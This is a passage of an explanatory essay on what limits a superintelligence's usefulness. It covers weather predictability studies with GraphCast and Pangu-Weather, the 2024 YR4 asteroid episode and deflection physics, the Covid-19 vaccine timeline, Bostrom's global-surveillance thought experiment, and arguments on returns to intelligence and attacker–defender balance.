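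Zhang and colleagues used much better models. They ran sets of ten 20-day forecasts from six starting dates on the European forecasting centre's operational model, which had a 9-kilometre grid. In one version the starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in measurements, and in the other by a tenth of that. The smaller starting errors extended useful forecasts by up to five days, to about 15 days, but helped much less with thunderstorms. The researchers checked their results with a pair of runs on an American model with a 3-kilometre grid.

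One of their cases was a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. The standard forecast made fifteen days ahead missed it. A second forecast, whose starting state differed by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States. In a Penn State release, the co-author Kerry Emanuel put the limit of weather prediction at around two weeks, close to Lorenz's estimate.

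These experiments compare a model with itself, so their results are only as reliable as the model's simulation of how errors grow. Vonich and Hakim report that other models have given somewhat longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### A month of skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They started from a reconstruction of the atmosphere on a past date, ran GraphCast forward, and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times for longer and longer forecasts.

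For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and the method never failed. In a subset of 61 runs, adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly.

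The method uses the later weather to find the right starting state, so these were not forecasts. The work also showed how much precision a long forecast needs. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days with 32-bit numbers because longer periods required ever finer adjustments, so they switched to 64-bit numbers for the 32-day runs. A 32-bit number records a temperature of 288 kelvins to within a few hundred-thousandths of a degree, far more finely than any weather station measures it.

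The adjusted starting states may also have worked partly by cancelling GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened this doubt. They adjusted a small set of numbers inside GraphCast without changing the starting state. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. They then adjusted the starting state but kept only the changes that also helped Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's improvement fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence for a longer limit.

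A second problem is that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz described. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The AI learns the average effect of these processes on large weather systems without the errors they introduce, which helps explain why its forecasts are so good. The same kind of model can be trained to run backwards and "predict" the weather 6.5 days into the past, which should be practically impossible for a system that loses energy to friction.

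The clearest evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version's forecasts are useful for 9.3 days, and its small errors grow slowly. The 1-hour version's forecasts are useful for only 2 days, and its small errors grow much faster, roughly as they do in physics-based models.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the butterfly effect in four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The failure was clearest in NeuralGCM, whose small-scale errors started more than ten times too small and remained too small. The test covered only one starting date.

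A month of forecast skill in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted that far ahead. The two-week limit has better support for now, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with physics-based models, so the result is still a reason to keep testing the limit.

### Where measurement becomes the limit

Computation is already a minor constraint on forecasts of large weather systems. Chen and colleagues note that AI models match or beat the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that finer grids bring diminishing returns in physics-based models, partly because the newly resolved small structures add errors that grow quickly.

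The remaining days have to come mostly from knowing the present weather better. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, expect about one more week, chiefly from data assimilation, which combines scattered measurements with a model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. Data assimilation takes computation, and a superintelligence might do it much better than people can, but it could not recover a difference in the atmosphere that affected no measurement. Reducing the starting errors also stops helping eventually. According to LMU Munich, if they were 1,000 times smaller than today's, rain and convection would dominate the early growth of errors and prevent further improvement even for large weather systems.

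On a nine-centimetre grid, the lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere would contain about 7 × 10^21 cells, far more than instruments could measure individually. If each cell had its own one-milligram sensor, the sensors would weigh seven trillion tonnes in total, about a thousandth of the mass of the atmosphere. Satellites and data assimilation reduce the number of instruments needed, but nearly all of the cells' starting values would still have to be inferred.

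Finer models would be more useful for questions that don't depend on the exact starting state. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2060, but a climate model can estimate how often heavy rain will fall there, just as a casino can predict its yearly takings but not each spin of the wheel. According to Vonich and Hakim, running a forecast many times from slightly different starting states also gives useful probabilities and averages for up to about 23 days.

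More computation would keep improving these estimates long after it had stopped extending daily forecasts. It could show how a planned sea wall would change flooding in each street, or how wind would carry smoke between buildings. For airflow, the benefit would end when the cells became smaller than the smallest eddies. For forests, soils and cities, it would end much sooner unless people also learned the rules that govern how these systems change.

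## Which tasks of protecting the world computation would limit

Computation is not the main limit on stopping an asteroid or a pandemic. In February 2025, astronomers had to wait for telescope observations to learn whether an asteroid might hit the Earth. In 2020, the world waited most of a year for a vaccine that took two days to design. Watching everybody on Earth for signs of a dangerous plot would take far more computing power than exists today. That amount is well within physical limits, and the harder problems are what the sensors could detect, who would consent to them and who would control them.

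### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to severely damage one region, and astronomers soon saw that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability of impact rose for weeks. On 18 February 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) put it at 2.8 per cent, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). NASA's estimate that day was 3.1 per cent, which *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes as NASA's highest ever for an object of that size or larger. NASA cut its estimate to 1.5 per cent a day later, and by 25 February ESA's was 0.001 per cent.

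It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Astronomers can't predict an asteroid's exact position years ahead, only a long, thin region that contains it. The Earth was a target 16,400 kilometres wide, somewhat wider than the planet because gravity pulls in near misses. If the region is 1.64 million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better measurements shrink the region to 550,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

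More computing power would not have brought the answer sooner. Astronomers made no observations between 9 and 15 February because the full Moon made the sky too bright. When they resumed, the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could measure its position usefully. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in impact probability to observations from the second half of February, most of them from some of the largest ground-based telescopes, in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*.

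Calculating how to deflect an asteroid takes little computation. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Sarah Greenstreet, 2019) describes a project that simulated 10,000 asteroids on collision courses and worked out how hard a push each would need. The calculations took months on desktop computers and less than a day on rented cloud computers.

Computation can help by searching old images for a newly discovered asteroid. In 2004 astronomers briefly estimated a nearly 3 per cent chance that the asteroid Apophis, about 375 metres across, would hit the Earth. The alarm ended within days, when they found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery. A similar search found a faint streak from 2024 YR4 in an image from 25 December 2024. A superintelligence could search every archive within minutes of a discovery, but it would find the asteroid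 only if a telescope had already recorded it.

When the asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view in spring 2025, it had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, and no telescope on the ground could see it again until 2028. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes how astronomers worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might detect the asteroid sooner, in two short windows in February 2026, against stars whose positions they knew very precisely.

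*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the observations cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's 2032 position from 23,000 kilometres to 720. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and it will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years. In the JWST images, it was about 25 times fainter than anything a telescope on the ground can detect. New surveys will find many more small asteroids that fade just as quickly, so de Wit and colleagues expect that the time available on powerful telescopes could limit how soon astronomers can judge the danger.

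### Pushing an asteroid aside

A small change in an asteroid's speed makes it reach the crossing point early or late, and the earlier the push, the smaller it can be. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated the push needed if the asteroid turned out to be heading for the Moon. In November 2028, four years before impact, a change of 0.022 to 0.22 centimetres per second would have been enough, depending on which part of the Moon it would hit. Fifty days before impact, it would have taken 31 to 310 centimetres per second, about 1,400 times as much.

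An early push would take little energy. The asteroid has a mass of roughly 250,000 tonnes. When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, debris thrown from the crater adds to the push, and Barbee and colleagues assume that this doubles the push. A 27-kilogram spacecraft arriving at 10 kilometres per second could then change the asteroid's speed by 0.22 centimetres per second. Its impact energy would be 1.4 × 10^9 joules, which a 100-megawatt data centre uses in 14 seconds. According to *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), the asteroid would have hit the Moon with about 3 × 10^16 joules, about 20 million times the spacecraft's impact energy. The largest push fifty days before impact would need a 38-tonne spacecraft at the same speed.

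Such a late push would also shatter the asteroid and could leave large pieces on course. As a rule of thumb, Barbee and colleagues keep the change in speed below a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose rock would fly off for good. For 2024 YR4 the limit is about 0.34 centimetres per second. Deflecting it from a course for the centre of the Earth would have taken a change of about 0.7 centimetres per second even in 2028, about twice the limit.

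NASA has tried this kind of deflection once, in 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun* gives the spacecraft's mass as 570 kilograms and its speed as about 22,530 kilometres an hour, so its kinetic energy was 1.1 × 10^10 joules. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports that the crash changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second. The same spacecraft would have changed the speed of the much lighter 2024 YR4 by about 3 centimetres per second, nearly nine times the limit for keeping that asteroid whole.

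Barbee and colleagues judged deflecting the asteroid impractical and preferred to break it into pieces no larger than 10 metres, with a heavy spacecraft or a nuclear explosion. Those missions could launch between late 2029 and April 2032. The best missions to inspect the asteroid first would have had to launch in late 2028, which left about three years to build them. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say that both spacecraft impacts and nuclear explosions need "years to decades" of warning.

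AI could speed up the design of a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, but people would still have to build it, wait for a launch window and fly it there. Warning time is the limiting factor, and it depends mostly on how many telescopes are used to search for asteroids.

### Two days of design and eleven months of waiting

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalized the design of a vaccine.

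| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | 13 January | 0 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 63 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 196 |
| Authorisation in the United States | 18 December | 340 |

Researchers spent much of this time waiting for biological processes in people. The large trial had 30,000 volunteers, who received two doses 28 days apart. Researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, so even the earliest volunteers could not contribute a result for six weeks. They then had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Of the first 95 cases, 90 were among volunteers who had received a placebo, which showed that the vaccine worked. The American regulator also wanted at least half of the volunteers to be followed for two months after their last dose. Including the gap between doses, that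 takes about three months, and better analysis cannot shorten it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that these vaccines should have been approved in about two months instead of nine. He thinks that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect needs much less testing. But the schedule of doses and safety checks in Moderna's trial was longer than two months, so approval that fast would have required regulators to accept less evidence or a different kind of trial, such as one that deliberately infects volunteers. Part of the delay was therefore a choice about risk, which a better computer cannot make for people.

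Manufacturing was the next constraint. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose similar vaccine was authorised slightly earlier, expected to make no more than 50 million doses by the end of 2020, enough to give two doses each to about 0.3 per cent of the world's population.

By 2026, AI had helped most clearly with the work that comes before trials. Amodei mentions AlphaFold and a related system, AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Genewein and colleagues mention groups of AI agents that propose rival hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Such tools speed up the search for a candidate. For the first Covid-19 vaccines, the last step of that search took two of the 342 days, so removing it would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time.

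That comparison understates how much AI could help, for two reasons. First, the two-day design relied on years of research into related viruses, which had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. AI could do similar groundwork on many families of viruses before an outbreak. Second, for some diseases, design is the slowest step. Researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, and a system that found a good design could save decades.

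The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Its plan depends on preparing designs, trial sites and factories in advance. AI could help with all three, but only designing the vaccines depends mainly on computation.

### Watching everybody

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used it, and outlawing it after the first explosion would not have prevented the destruction of more cities.

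He argues that if such a technology appears, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless governments can reliably stop individuals from acting and cooperate worldwide. To show what this could involve, he describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of danger and alerts human officers. He does not recommend building it now and warns that it could strengthen tyrants.

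Assigning one brain-equivalent to each of eight billion people would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At 10^13 FLOP/J, the efficiency of chips in early 2025, the system would draw 800 gigawatts, nearly 15 times the average power of all data centres that year. This is 100 watts per person, or about $88 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The system would also need about 460 million of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. At the 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J that Davidson and colleagues give for machines near the Landauer limit, the same computation would need about 270 kilowatts.

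The power needed to monitor everyone depends heavily on how much computation a brain performs. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, a system that used one brain-equivalent to watch each person would draw 80 terawatts with chips from early 2025, four times humanity's total energy supply. But watching someone probably takes much less than a full brain-equivalent. Most people spend most of the day asleep or doing something obviously harmless, so a small program could do the first check and start a larger one when something looked odd. Computation would be a serious obstacle today, but only a minor one if a civilisation had much better chips.

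Sensors would remain an obstacle. An AI can reason only about what the cameras and microphones record, and someone growing a virus in a basement can leave the tag upstairs. Even a perfect recording may not be enough, because a flask with a dangerous virus can look just like a flask with a harmless one. Video from every person, even at a modest one million bits per second, would also come to about 86 million terabytes a day.

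Missing information leads to false alarms. If the system wrongly accused one person in a million each day, it would raise 8,000 false alarms. If it also caught ten real plotters a day, only about one alarm in 800 would be real. Better reasoning would reduce errors from misreading the evidence, but not errors from having too little of it.

Getting every country to consent is even harder. If a single laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, one country's refusal to take part could defeat the whole system. Forcing that country to join could start the kind of war the system is meant to prevent.

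The critics' best argument is that such a system could be abused, since one that can find everyone who plans an attack can also find everyone who plans a protest. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), written before Bostrom's paper, that totalitarian governments have been unstable partly because free countries existed beside them, and that a totalitarian world government would have no such rivals. Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Bostrom in "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World" (2022) that an all-powerful global government would itself be a grave danger.

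Bostrom's best answer is that nobody could build such a system in time after a black ball appeared, so refusing to prepare is also risky. Nobody can measure either risk, but the evidence for them is unequal, since history has many examples of governments abusing surveillance and none yet of an invention that lets anyone destroy a city from home.

Monitoring a few suppliers rather than everyone's private life avoids much of this conflict. For example, many companies that make DNA to order already check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen, which takes little computation. Such checks work only as long as the dangerous step depends on something that few people can supply.

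### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much output grows when a business adds one more worker or machine and nothing else. Amodei asks the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a world with plenty of intelligence may run short of something else. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things could still hold it back:

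- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead, as with weather beyond about two weeks.
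- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the duty not to harm people.
- Physical laws, including the speed of light and the Landauer limit.

Vaccine trials run into the first of these, asteroid warnings into the second and mass surveillance into the fourth.

Amodei still predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talent could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and equipment need several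 rounds of trial and error.

If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. A tenfold gain requires cutting the total time by nine tenths, so the tenfold figure assumes that AI would also eliminate most of the time spent on experiments.

People who expect more from superintelligence think it could get around such bottlenecks by finding another way to reach the same goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" (2008) gives an extreme version of this view, claiming that a superintelligence could think of general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three frames of video of a falling apple. On this view, people need many experiments because they learn little from each one.

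Amodei accepts a milder version of this view. He writes that, over time, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or by building a larger particle accelerator. He disagrees with the stronger view mainly about how quickly this can happen.

Running more AI researchers could also help. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work. Davidson and colleagues add that AI could improve its own software, chips and chip factories, and each improvement would help with the next. The software improvements don't need new factories.

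Genewein and colleagues also describe the best objection to Yudkowsky's claim, a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It concerns a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Even if it guessed the right theory, somebody would have to test the theory against observations. The hypothesis is about today's kind of model, though, and a system that learned from its own experiments might not have this weakness.

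The evidence since 2024 supports high returns to intelligence where a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including an AI proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Ideas in such work can be tested in seconds or days, so these results provide little evidence about how fast AI could finish a vaccine trial.

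The search for the asteroid 2024 YR4 offers some evidence about how the physical world limits such tasks, although people did the thinking rather than a superintelligence. Most had assumed that the next measurements would have to wait until 2028. A clever plan for using an existing telescope shortened the wait by two years, which is the kind of result the optimists predict. But the plan depended on the decades engineers had spent building that telescope.

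Amodei's account fits the next few years better, and the opposing case gets stronger the longer a superintelligence has to work. Protecting the world often involves a deadline, which favours his account. A system with 30 years' warning could build new telescopes and a fleet of spacecraft, but one with 50 days would have to use whatever people had already built.

### Attackers have the same limits

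Attackers and defenders face the same ceiling on computation, so a high ceiling does not by itself make the world safer. The Landauer limit and the speed of light apply equally to a computer designing a vaccine and one designing a pathogen. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts his discussion of AI's dangers with the same definition of powerful AI he had used to discuss its benefits. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both sides in cyberattacks to use far more of it.

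Whether the attacker or the defender benefits depends on how much work the task demands of each. Encryption favours the defender, because a longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender. Pandemics favour the attacker, because a virus copies itself in the people it infects, while defenders have to manufacture, transport and inject every dose of vaccine.

Protecting software is a less clear case. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and drafted repairs for them. The flaws would let a user with limited access take over a machine. Defenders can run this kind of search before attackers do and fix what it finds, but they then have to install the repairs on every machine, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

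Some protective tools can also be used as weapons. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Better computing would make it easier to calculate how to do either.

A lead in computing power helps defenders with tasks that depend on computation, but at very large scales it might not be enough. Signals take 17 minutes to cross a swarm of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit, so an attacker who planned and acted in one place could finish before news of the attack reached the rest of the swarm.
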